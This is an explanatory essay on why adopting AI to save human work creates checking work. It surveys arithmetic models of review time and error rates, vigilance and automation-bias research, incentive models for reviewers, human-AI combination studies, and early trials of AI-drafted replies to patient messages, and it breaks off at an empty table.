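# The human verification paradox: why AI adopted to save human work creates checking work

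## Why organisations adopt AI and why the checking returns

Someone skilled at prompting a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. A colleague who knows the subject then needs hours to read it, remove the invented facts, rewrite the weak parts and sign it off. Tate and Yang give this example in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, written after a panel discussion with people from industry. They reckon that the drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now swapped.

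Shifting work from drafting to reviewing does no harm by itself. If a report used to take 40 hours to draft and 10 to review, and now takes half an hour to draft and still 10 to review, the reviewer does 95% of the work and the organisation saves 79% of the time. The saving disappears when the drafter, with most of the week now free, sends over five reports instead of one, because the five take 52.5 hours in total, slightly longer than the single report used to take.

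The human verification paradox arises when an organisation adopts AI because its people cannot handle the volume of work, then relies on people to check the AI's output, which is also voluminous. This is a tension, not a logical contradiction. Checking can be much quicker than doing the work, and in those cases the AI helps.

The paradox has no settled name. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* calls it a "verification tax", and the software researcher Martin Monperrus writes of an "AI asymmetry problem". Legal scholars call it the "verification-value paradox", an idea that a practising lawyer criticises in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* for resting on no new evidence. A tax takes only part of the gain from AI, whereas in the legal version checking cancels all of it. One survey of scientists, cited by the economist Peter Achim in *The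 Verification Bottleneck* (2026), fits the milder claim better. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking, so a majority spend a quarter or less.

### Why people stay in the loop

Scientific publishing shows the kind of overload that makes AI attractive. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Researchers accepted 22% of invitations to review in 2024, down from 43% in 2018. Some of the increase in submissions comes from AI itself, since scientists who start using language models write more papers. Other organisations adopt AI to cut costs. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the goal was to reduce an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

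Organisations mostly set up some form of human oversight for AI, although they could in principle release its output unchecked. Human oversight, often called having a "human in the loop", means that a person can examine, correct or stop what an AI system does.

The most obvious reason checking returns is that AI systems still make mistakes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of false references in legal documents, found no consistent fall in their frequency across eight generations of ChatGPT, while courts had more filings to check and more citations in each. Liability is another reason. The law treats an AI tool as property, so the tool cannot owe anyone a duty, and responsibility falls on a person or a company. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers check AI-written briefs because a court's sanctions cost more than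 the checking does. In many of these fields, the duty to check is older than AI. Organisations also need public trust, and a hospital would probably lose some patients if it told them nobody had read their results.

These reasons call for different kinds of checking. An organisation worried about mistakes needs someone to find them, but one worried about liability may need only a quick signature. That leaves room for rubber-stamping, which means approving output without examining it enough to find an error. Firms also face financial pressure to cut checking. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, an AI officer at George Washington University's business school, offers a hypothetical in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall expects firms to advertise the three minutes and eventually be tempted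 to drop the person.

### The arithmetic of one office

The checking load is the time people spend reviewing AI output, calculated as the number of items reviewed times the minutes spent on each. For example, an office might answer 1,000 enquiries a day by hand at 10 minutes each, which takes 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours. If an AI system drafts every answer and staff check each draft in 4 minutes, the checking load is 4,000 minutes, or 67 hours, so the office saves 100 hours a day.

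That saving disappears if the volume grows 2.5 times, because 2,500 drafts at 4 minutes each take 167 hours again. The break-even figure is the time to do an item divided by the time to check it, here 10 minutes over 4. Whether this is a failure depends on where the extra enquiries come from. If 1,500 people a day had been writing in and getting no reply, the same staff now serve all of them, which is a success. If the extra enquiries exist only because AI has made them easy to write, the staff are as busy as before and their extra work achieves little.

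Beyond the break-even volume, the office can't keep checking every draft as thoroughly without more staff time. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) states that, for journals, if output grows k-fold and reviewing capacity stays the same, the time available per item falls to about 1/k of what it was. With 5,000 enquiries and 167 staff hours, the office has 2 minutes for each draft.

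Bad drafts reduce the saving. Suppose one draft in five is unusable and staff have to write those answers themselves. The day's work then takes 4,000 minutes of checking and 2,000 of writing, or 100 hours in total. The saving shrinks to 67 hours, and the break-even volume drops from 2.5 times to about 1.7 times. If three drafts in five are unusable, there is no saving.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from real professional tasks, compares how long experts take working alone with how long they take when they use AI and review its work. Experts reported spending an average of 404 minutes on each task, and other professionals checked these reports. Reviewing an AI's attempt took a measured average of 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its attempt 90 times faster than the expert. After adding the review, and a full redo whenever the AI's version failed to beat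 the expert's own, the speed-up was 1.12 times with one attempt and 1.39 times with repeated attempts. With the older GPT-4o, experts worked at 0.87 times the speed they reached alone.

Those models are now outdated, and the redo rule was harsh, since graders most often described GPT-5's losing attempts as acceptable but weaker than the human's. But the limit set by review time does not depend on the model. The independent researcher Solomon Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft of a task that takes 404 minutes unaided, AI can make the work at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times as fast. Even with perfect drafts, the expert could exceed that limit only by reviewing faster or reviewing less.

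### What a caught error costs

So far the office example has covered hours of work but not mistakes. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, and the catch rate is the share of those errors that the human reviewer detects. If the error rate is 5% and the catch rate is one third, and we leave out unusable drafts for simplicity, staff catch about 17 of the 50 wrong drafts each day and send out about 33. The 67 hours of checking work out to about 4 hours for each error caught.

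The supplier then improves the AI, and the error rate drops to 1%. The staff spend as long checking as before and catch 3 errors, one for every 20 hours of checking. If they stopped checking altogether, 10 wrong answers would go out, less than a third of the number they missed before the improvement.

Whether 4 or 20 hours is worth spending depends on how long a missed error takes to correct. The last column below assumes 10 hours per missed error.

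| Error rate | Drafts checked | Checking hours | Errors caught | Errors missed | Hours per catch | Total hours with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0 | 0 | 50 | – | 500 |
| 5% | all | 67 | 17 | 33 | 4 | 400 |
| 1% | all | 67 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 133 |
| 1% | none | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 100 |

The day's work took 167 hours by hand, on the generous assumption that the staff never made a mistake. Checking the 5% system's output is well worth doing, but even then the AI is not worth using. The 1% system is worth using, and checking its output is a waste of time. Better AI can therefore make the result safer while making checking less worthwhile. The office may also never notice that the 5% system is losing it money, because the repairs often fall on somebody else, such as the customer. Its own records would show a drop from 167 hours to 67.

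Lijo derives a general rule for a reviewer who can choose how long to look. Checking saves time only while the error rate is above a threshold. The threshold is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, divided by the difference between the time it takes to clean up after missing it and the time it takes to repair it on the spot. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and cleaning up after a miss takes 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

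In the model, while the AI's error rate stays above the threshold, a well-informed reviewer lets errors through at the same rate however much the AI improves, because each improvement makes it sensible to spend less time checking. The work gets done faster, but fewer errors get through only once the AI is good enough to use without checking. An office that cuts its checking with each new version should not expect fewer complaints until then.

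All this requires knowing the error rate, which someone has to find by checking. Lijo calculates that an office needs about 350 checked drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 0.85%. Lijo also ran an experiment with AI reviewers, telling some of them that drafts were wrong 3% of the time when the true rate was 30%. They mostly skipped the checks, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate let none through. The experiment had no human subjects, but a manager who trusts the error rate in a sales brochure is in much the same position.

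The table also keeps the catch rate at one third as errors become rarer, which may overstate how many errors human reviewers catch. Researchers describe several ways people miss things. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer a person monitors for them. Review fatigue is the tendency to take less care while working through many similar items, and it is called approval fatigue when the items are requests for permission. An organisation can measure its own catch rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real items.

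### When the queue is already long

Reviewers may also check less for a reason other than inattention. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models an office as a queue in which missed errors come back later as extra work for the same team. In this model, AI relieves an overloaded office only if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the job by hand, regardless of how fast the AI writes.

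Suppose the invented office has only 120 staff hours for its 167 hours of manual work, so the backlog grows every day. By their formula, the office can stop the growth by sending 47% of the enquiries through the AI at 4 minutes each. With the 5% system and its 10-hour repairs, the AI route averages 24 minutes per enquiry if the same staff do the repairs, and no share of enquiries sent through it would stop the growth.

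Average time per task can also be misleading. In one of their simulated cases, the AI route takes an average of 0.85 hours per task, compared with 1 hour by hand, but tasks wait longer for attention unless the office is running at more than about 76% of capacity. This happens because an occasional missed error comes back and blocks the queue for hours.

In a long queue, each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a sensible reviewer examines only the riskier drafts and passes the rest. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in their model, the queue lengthened and scrutiny fell. The reviewer's threshold for examining a draft rose from an 11% suspected chance of error to 33%. The result is theoretical and uses illustrative numbers, but it does not depend on staff being lazy or inattentive.

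### Is the capacity to check fixed?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They argue that as the cost of having machines do work falls towards zero, the human capacity to verify that work becomes the scarce resource that limits growth.

They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost to verify is w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is the expert's experience. t is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler reports and years for a venture capital investment. Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than the wage, and they verify it only when the cost fits their budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into the paper's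 "Runaway Risk Zone", and more computing power pushes more tasks into it.

Two further mechanisms make the problem worse over time. First, people gain experience by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops producing future checkers. Second, the corrections that senior staff make become training data for the systems that replace them. The paper supports the first mechanism with a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the mechanism, but it doesn't directly measure anyone's ability to check.

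In the model by Catalini and colleagues, total human hours are fixed, but what an hour of checking achieves is not. Simulated practice can build experience, better logs and monitoring can shorten the wait to find out whether work was right, and stricter liability can raise the budget for checking. They prove that each of these enlarges the share of work that people can affordably verify. The publicity for their paper, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". Catalini and colleagues instead assume that checking capacity grows slowly while computing power grows fast. That is easier to believe, and it is a forecast about investment and training more than about biology.

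The scarcity is also partly a matter of definition. When a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test, the authors count it as execution instead of verification. "Verification" is then by definition the part that machines cannot do, so it stays scarce. For an office, the useful question is how large that part is. The authors name protein folding and mathematical proof as areas where checking an answer takes far less effort than finding it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar distinction between automatic checks, which lower the human effort per item, and routine reports that a person has to read, which take effort in proportion to their number.

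The formula for verification cost is also somewhat doubtful, because it charges an expert's wage for the whole wait until the outcome is known. The paper's justification is that the checker is responsible for all that time. But the model therefore counts a one-hour review of a five-year plan as five years of exposure, and much of the paper's pessimism about corporate strategy and public policy follows from that choice.

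A bigger difficulty is how the model values work that nobody verifies. In its production equation, only the verifiable share of machine work adds to output, and the rest counts for nothing or does harm. But the office whose system has a 1% error rate sends out 990 correct answers a day without checking any, and it would be strange to treat those as worthless. The assumption suits work where one rare failure is ruinous or stays hidden for years, but it is a poor fit for routine correspondence.

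Not everyone who has to check AI output can rely on the AI getting better. The invented office picks its own system and can learn its error rate, but a journal or a court has to deal with whatever it receives, including the output of people who use worse tools. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this objection to waiting for better models, and it seems right for institutions that receive other people's AI output.

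Checking capacity can shrink as well as grow. In Achim's model of peer review, reviewers volunteer their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. When papers are easier to produce, weak ones pass for strong ones more easily. This makes the average review less worthwhile, so reviewers may withdraw. Better initial screening and checking tools have the opposite effect.

Firms face similar choices and often make them late. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies tend to budget for AI licences before budgeting for anyone to verify the results. It predicts that they will turn to triage, sorting items by risk so that riskier ones get more human attention, before they hire reviewers without limit. Triage, sampling and machine checks all allow the same hours of human review to cover more work.

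Checking capacity depends on how carefully people check as well as on their hours. The economists Fahn and Li point to evidence that people check less carefully when an algorithm makes the first check, because they believe the system has already done the job. A firm can add a checking tool, keep the same reviewers for the same 67 hours, and get less checking from them.

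## Why people miss the errors of a mostly reliable machine

The share of errors that staff in the invented office catch would probably fall below a third once the AI's error rate dropped from 5% to 1%. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people watch for rare faults. They have found that attention fades and that people misplace their trust in the machine. They have also found that even a fresh, attentive reviewer can miss an error simply because errors are rare, and that people can lose the knowledge they need to judge a machine's work. Economists add that carefully checking a good system may not be worth the worker's effort. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another, so it helps to distinguish them.

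### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test he built. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the volunteer had to report the skip. That is one skip for every 100 movements, the same as the error rate of the office's better AI.

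Volunteers missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and those who carried on for two hours did not recover. Those who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour then did as well as they had at the start. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75% over the session. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%. So even fresh observers missed between 15% and a third of the signals.

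Mackworth also warned one group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference. A telephone message after an hour, telling the volunteer to try harder, sharply improved performance. The ringing may have helped as much as the words, since other interruptions also work. In a 1958 experiment described in the review, a 30-second pause every five minutes removed much of the decline.

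Researchers still disagree about why watchers report fewer signals over time. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary movement, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. They may see as well as ever but want stronger evidence before reporting anything, which is called a shift in criterion. Or they may be daydreaming. Two teams published opposite answers in 1963, and the review concludes that no single explanation will cover every case. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggested that volunteers begin by expecting too many signals and then cut their reports until these match the true rate. If so, part of the decline comes from learning that faults are rare rather than from tiredness, which matters a good deal for checking AI.

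Mackworth's clock is an imperfect model of office work. The skip lasted only an instant, but a draft letter stays on the screen, and a tired reviewer can reread it. Reviewers of AI text also usually have plenty to look at. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a survey of 1,488 workers by Boston Consulting Group researchers, who linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12% more mental fatigue. That fatigue seems more likely to come from too much reading than from boredom.

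### When errors are rare

People easily miss rare things, even in the first minutes of a shift. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed volunteers a long series of cluttered pictures and asked whether each contained a target. When they cut the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

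Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast-cancer cases in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players get few chances to learn what a very rare item looks like. Reviewers likewise get few chances to learn what an AI's more unusual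 mistakes look like.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", a very large effect. The paper found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Still, the pattern suggests that people could have recognised most of the rare errors they miss. They demand more evidence before they call something an error, and they may also stop searching sooner.

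Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the rarity effect mainly to mind wandering instead. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect in most of their analyses. The measure relies on self-reports, and the experimenters did not control whose mind wandered, so the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. If the finding holds up, the rarity effect has more in common with the fading attention Mackworth described than most researchers have assumed.

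Feedback can make checking better or worse. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance better when they learned how they were doing. In the picture searches, people who learned after every trial whether they had been right showed a larger shift towards answering "absent". Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. An office that repeatedly tells its reviewers that the drafts they checked were fine may be training them to expect no errors.

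Telling people to be careful does little because, as Wolfe explains in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, we have little voluntary control over how hard we look for rare things. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists more elaborate interventions that did little better. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets more often, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Filming volunteers improved their detection in general but did not reduce this tendency. Stronger motivation does seem to reduce it, as the 2025 experiments with false feedback found.

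Wolfe's team tried seven remedies in 2007. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker and colleagues tried spreading the extra targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, of which 10% held a target. For 50 of the students, the researchers scattered another 50 displays with known targets among these. The other 52 students got their 50 extra displays in a single burst halfway through, and half of those displays held a target. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when a second experiment used two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to whichever kind appeared more often in the added displays. By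 analogy, reviewers who keep meeting planted errors in dates may get better at finding wrong dates but not invented court cases. The analogy is limited because searching for a letter T is very different from reading an argument.

### Following the machine

Mackworth's volunteers relied only on their own eyes. A person checking an AI system also sees the system's answer, which changes how they look for errors. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simple simulated flight task. Some students used only the gauges, while others also had an automated aid that announced when something needed attention. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

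When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event more often than students without one. Psychologists call this an error of omission. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, many students took the action anyway, which is an error of commission. Radiologists reading mammograms have also followed wrong AI suggestions.

A clerk in the invented office would make an error of omission if the AI failed to mark an enquiry as urgent and the clerk, relying on the AI's urgent marks, overlooked a gas leak mentioned in the third paragraph. Sending the AI's draft granting a refund, even though the open file shows the deadline has passed, would be an error of commission.

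In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught participants specifically about automation bias, after which they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events as before. This makes sense, because even a sceptic has nothing to question when the aid stays silent. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce their errors, which again suggests that the errors are partly due to a lack of effort.

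In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap because both arise when people direct their attention away from something a machine seems to be handling. This is usually reasonable, since someone with several jobs to do ought to spend less time watching a reliable machine.

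Language models may make people even more likely to miss errors. Hallsworth points out that they explain themselves fluently and admit to doubts, so they seem to have an internal supervisor who would speak up if anything were wrong. A reviewer who believes this has a reason to check less carefully. Hallsworth presents this as a new danger but does not test it. The old simulator experiments cannot settle the question either, because their aids did not explain themselves.

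### Losing the skill and the context

The people in these experiments could mostly have recognised the error if they had looked properly. Automation can also weaken that ability, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators used to keep their skill by doing the routine work. Once that work is automated, they are out of practice when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

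Besides skill, the operator lacks current knowledge of the plant. Someone who has been running it by hand for the past hour knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next, but someone who arrives because of an alarm has to work that out under pressure. Similarly, a person who writes a 50-page report knows which figures came from a doubtful source, but a colleague reviewing an AI's version has only the finished pages and must reconstruct the rest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most spending on operator training.

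Hallsworth cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. The autopilot cut out, the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, and the pilot put the aircraft into a stall and then misread the instruments. Hallsworth attributes these errors to skills the pilots had not used for years. One accident cannot show how much of the failure was due to lost skill and how much to confusion in a frightening situation.

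The evidence for this cause is mostly cases and reasoning, because a loss of skill that takes years will not appear in a one-hour experiment. Laboratory studies may also overstate how well people oversee machines, because their volunteers have not spent years letting a machine do the work. Some people who work with AI every day are already concerned. An employee of the AI company Anthropic quoted by Hallsworth worried less about losing skills for their own sake than about becoming unable to supervise AI safely.

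### What a careful check is worth to the worker

Checking takes effort even for an alert and skilled reviewer, and someone who earns the same with or without checking has little financial reason to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, studied what an employer must pay to motivate a person to check an AI's work. They found that the required payment rises as the AI becomes more reliable, a result they call the "human-AI contracting paradox."

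In a simplified model, the AI is wrong with probability p, a check finds an existing error with probability d, and the employer pays a bonus b for each error caught. Checking one item then earns the worker p × d × b on average. A worker who cares only about money and effort will check if this is at least c, the amount of money that would just make up for the effort of checking. The bonus must therefore be at least c/(pd). With c = 1 and d = 1, the smallest sufficient bonus is 10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 100 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

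A larger bonus need not raise the employer's total bill, because the employer pays it less often. If 1,000 items have a 1% error rate and the reviewer catches all ten errors at 100 each, the employer pays 1,000, which exactly covers the effort of 1,000 checks. But an employer can only pay this way if it knows which drafts the AI got wrong and which of those the reviewer corrected.

Often the employer sees only whether the finished work is correct. Checking raises the chance of correct work by p × d, so the payment for each correct item must also be at least c/(pd). The employer now owes this payment on every correct item, including the great majority the AI got right by itself.

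| AI error rate | Smallest sufficient payment | Total per 1,000 items, paying for catches | Total per 1,000 items, paying for correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose the employer pays for correct work and each missed error costs it 5,000. With the 1% system, unchecked errors cost an average of 50 per item and motivating the reviewer costs 100, so the employer drops the checking. With the 10% system, motivating the reviewer costs only 10 per item and no errors get through, so the employer is better off with the worse AI. This is wasteful, because checking the better system would take only 1 unit of effort per item and prevent 50 in losses.

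In Wharton's summary of the full model, a rational firm may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans similarly find, using a related model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that a firm that wants a person to make an effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

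Bastani and Cachon also find that firms do better with an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. If all the errors of the system with a 1% error rate fall in a recognisable tenth of the items, the reviewer can ignore the rest. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so by the simple formula the smallest sufficient bonus falls from 100 to 10.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If the employer pays a fixed amount per correct item, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate, as in the table. Even under more elaborate schemes, the required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero, as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work. But the minimum they prove for these schemes rises much more slowly. For a risk-neutral worker, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which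 only triples when the error rate drops from 10% to 0.1%. Practical schemes may not come close to that minimum.

One proposal is to pay reviewers for correcting errors planted by the employer. If the employer plants a wrong answer in 5% of the items and pays 20 units for each one the reviewer corrects, checking earns an average of 1 unit per item, however good the AI is. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from the AI's own.

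The paradox also assumes that the employer can reward workers but not punish them, since pay in the model by Yin and colleagues cannot fall below zero. A doctor or lawyer who could lose a licence over a missed error faces something closer to a fine, and a large enough fine motivates checking without any payment for the correct items. Many people also check because they care about the work. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That seems likely for routine correspondence and less obvious for surgery, but the model cannot show whether it is true because its workers weigh only pay against effort.

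### People and AI compared with either alone

Human review might still be worthwhile despite all these causes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. An organisation that already knew which was better could therefore have used that one alone.

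The average combines gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

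Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, human review works best on the tasks where the organisation least needs AI. AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023, so cases like the hotel reviews, where AI outperforms people, are probably now more typical.

Combinations also did better at creating things, with an average gain of 0.19, than at choosing between options, with an average loss of 0.27. The gain is based on 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Neither the AI's explanations nor its stated confidence made a reliable difference.

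These experiments mostly measured average performance, but organisations usually keep a human reviewer to stop the rare disaster, which an average can hide. The volunteers also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials without practice. Only ten of the papers had conditions in which participants found out the correct answers.

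With such feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17), though either result could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without. Explanations apparently help people who can find out whether to believe them. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, and the gain of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, so the revision is promising but tentative. It also seems to conflict with the picture searches, where feedback on every trial made people more likely to assume that nothing was wrong. Feedback may teach people which answers to doubt when the AI is often wrong, but teach them to stop looking for errors when the AI is almost always right.

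The hotel reviews also show the opposite failure. Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 73%, so the people who scored 69% must have rejected correct advice more often than they corrected bad advice. Professionals do this too. Alex Moehring and colleagues gave hundreds of radiologists an AI tool that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, and on average they did no better with it than without it. Moehring explains in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it often used the same information they did. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes such under-use more to people's overconfidence in themselves than to distrust of AI.

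Wrongly rejecting good output matters more as the AI improves, because there is more good output to reject. Suppose the office's AI gets 1% of drafts wrong, or 10 out of 1,000. A suspicious reviewer catches 5 of those errors but also spoils 1% of the 990 good drafts by "correcting" them, which adds about 10 new errors. The office now sends out about 15 wrong answers instead of 10. If a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled draft, the review is still worthwhile, because it cuts total harm from the equivalent of 100 spoiled drafts to about 60. If the two do equal harm, the office would be better off without the review.

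## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

Doctors who use AI drafts to answer patients do much the same job as the staff of the invented office, and several hospitals have timed them. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States now have a patient portal, where patients can write to their doctors between visits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic increased the number of messages by 157%, and that it has stayed high. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes of inbox work a day, with 37% of it outside working hours. Hospitals tried charging for messages and sharing them among teams before they tried AI.

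Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023. Many US health systems have since adopted the tool, according to the American Society of Nephrology's statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool worked at Stanford. When a message arrived, one language model sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then wrote a draft using instructions for that category, the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the notes from the last visit. The clinician saw the message with the draft and clicked either "start with draft" or "start blank reply". Clinicians who started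 with the draft could edit it, replace it or send it unchanged.

Clinicians used to read a message and write an answer. With AI drafting, they also have to read the draft, decide whether it is any good and correct it.

### The first deployments

Stanford's pilot ran for five weeks in July and August 2023 and covered 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians. On average, they used 20% of the drafts available to them, though primary care pharmacists used 44% and primary care nurses used 11%. Replies took an average of 12 seconds longer than before the pilot, but this could easily be chance, because the variation between clinicians is compatible with anything from about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds lost per reply. The average also includes the many replies written without a draft, so drafts could still have saved useful time on the few replies that used them. Clinicians who answered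 surveys both before and after the pilot reported less mental strain and exhaustion afterwards.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison at the University of California San Diego. Their paper, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned the 52 who volunteered to try the tool to get it either immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 never had it.

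With drafts, physicians spent 22% longer (about 6 seconds) reading before they began to reply, and 6% less time (about 4 seconds) writing, though the drop in writing time may be chance. These changes are small and nearly cancel out. Replies were 18% longer. Some of the extra reading time may have another cause, because the median reading time of the group still waiting for drafts rose from 25 to 29 seconds.

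Tai-Seale and colleagues also printed some of the drafts next to the replies that physicians sent. One draft contained an offer to prescribe the dose of a drug that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the draft's friendly remarks about the patient's holiday in Thailand, but replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and a question about what the patient thought. In another reply about a painful elbow, the physician kept only the draft's first sentence.

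In 2024, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. Clinicians clicked "start with draft" for 58% of the replies, but many then discarded most of the draft. The table gives median times, so the reading and writing times do not add up exactly to the total.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
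|---|---|---|---|---|
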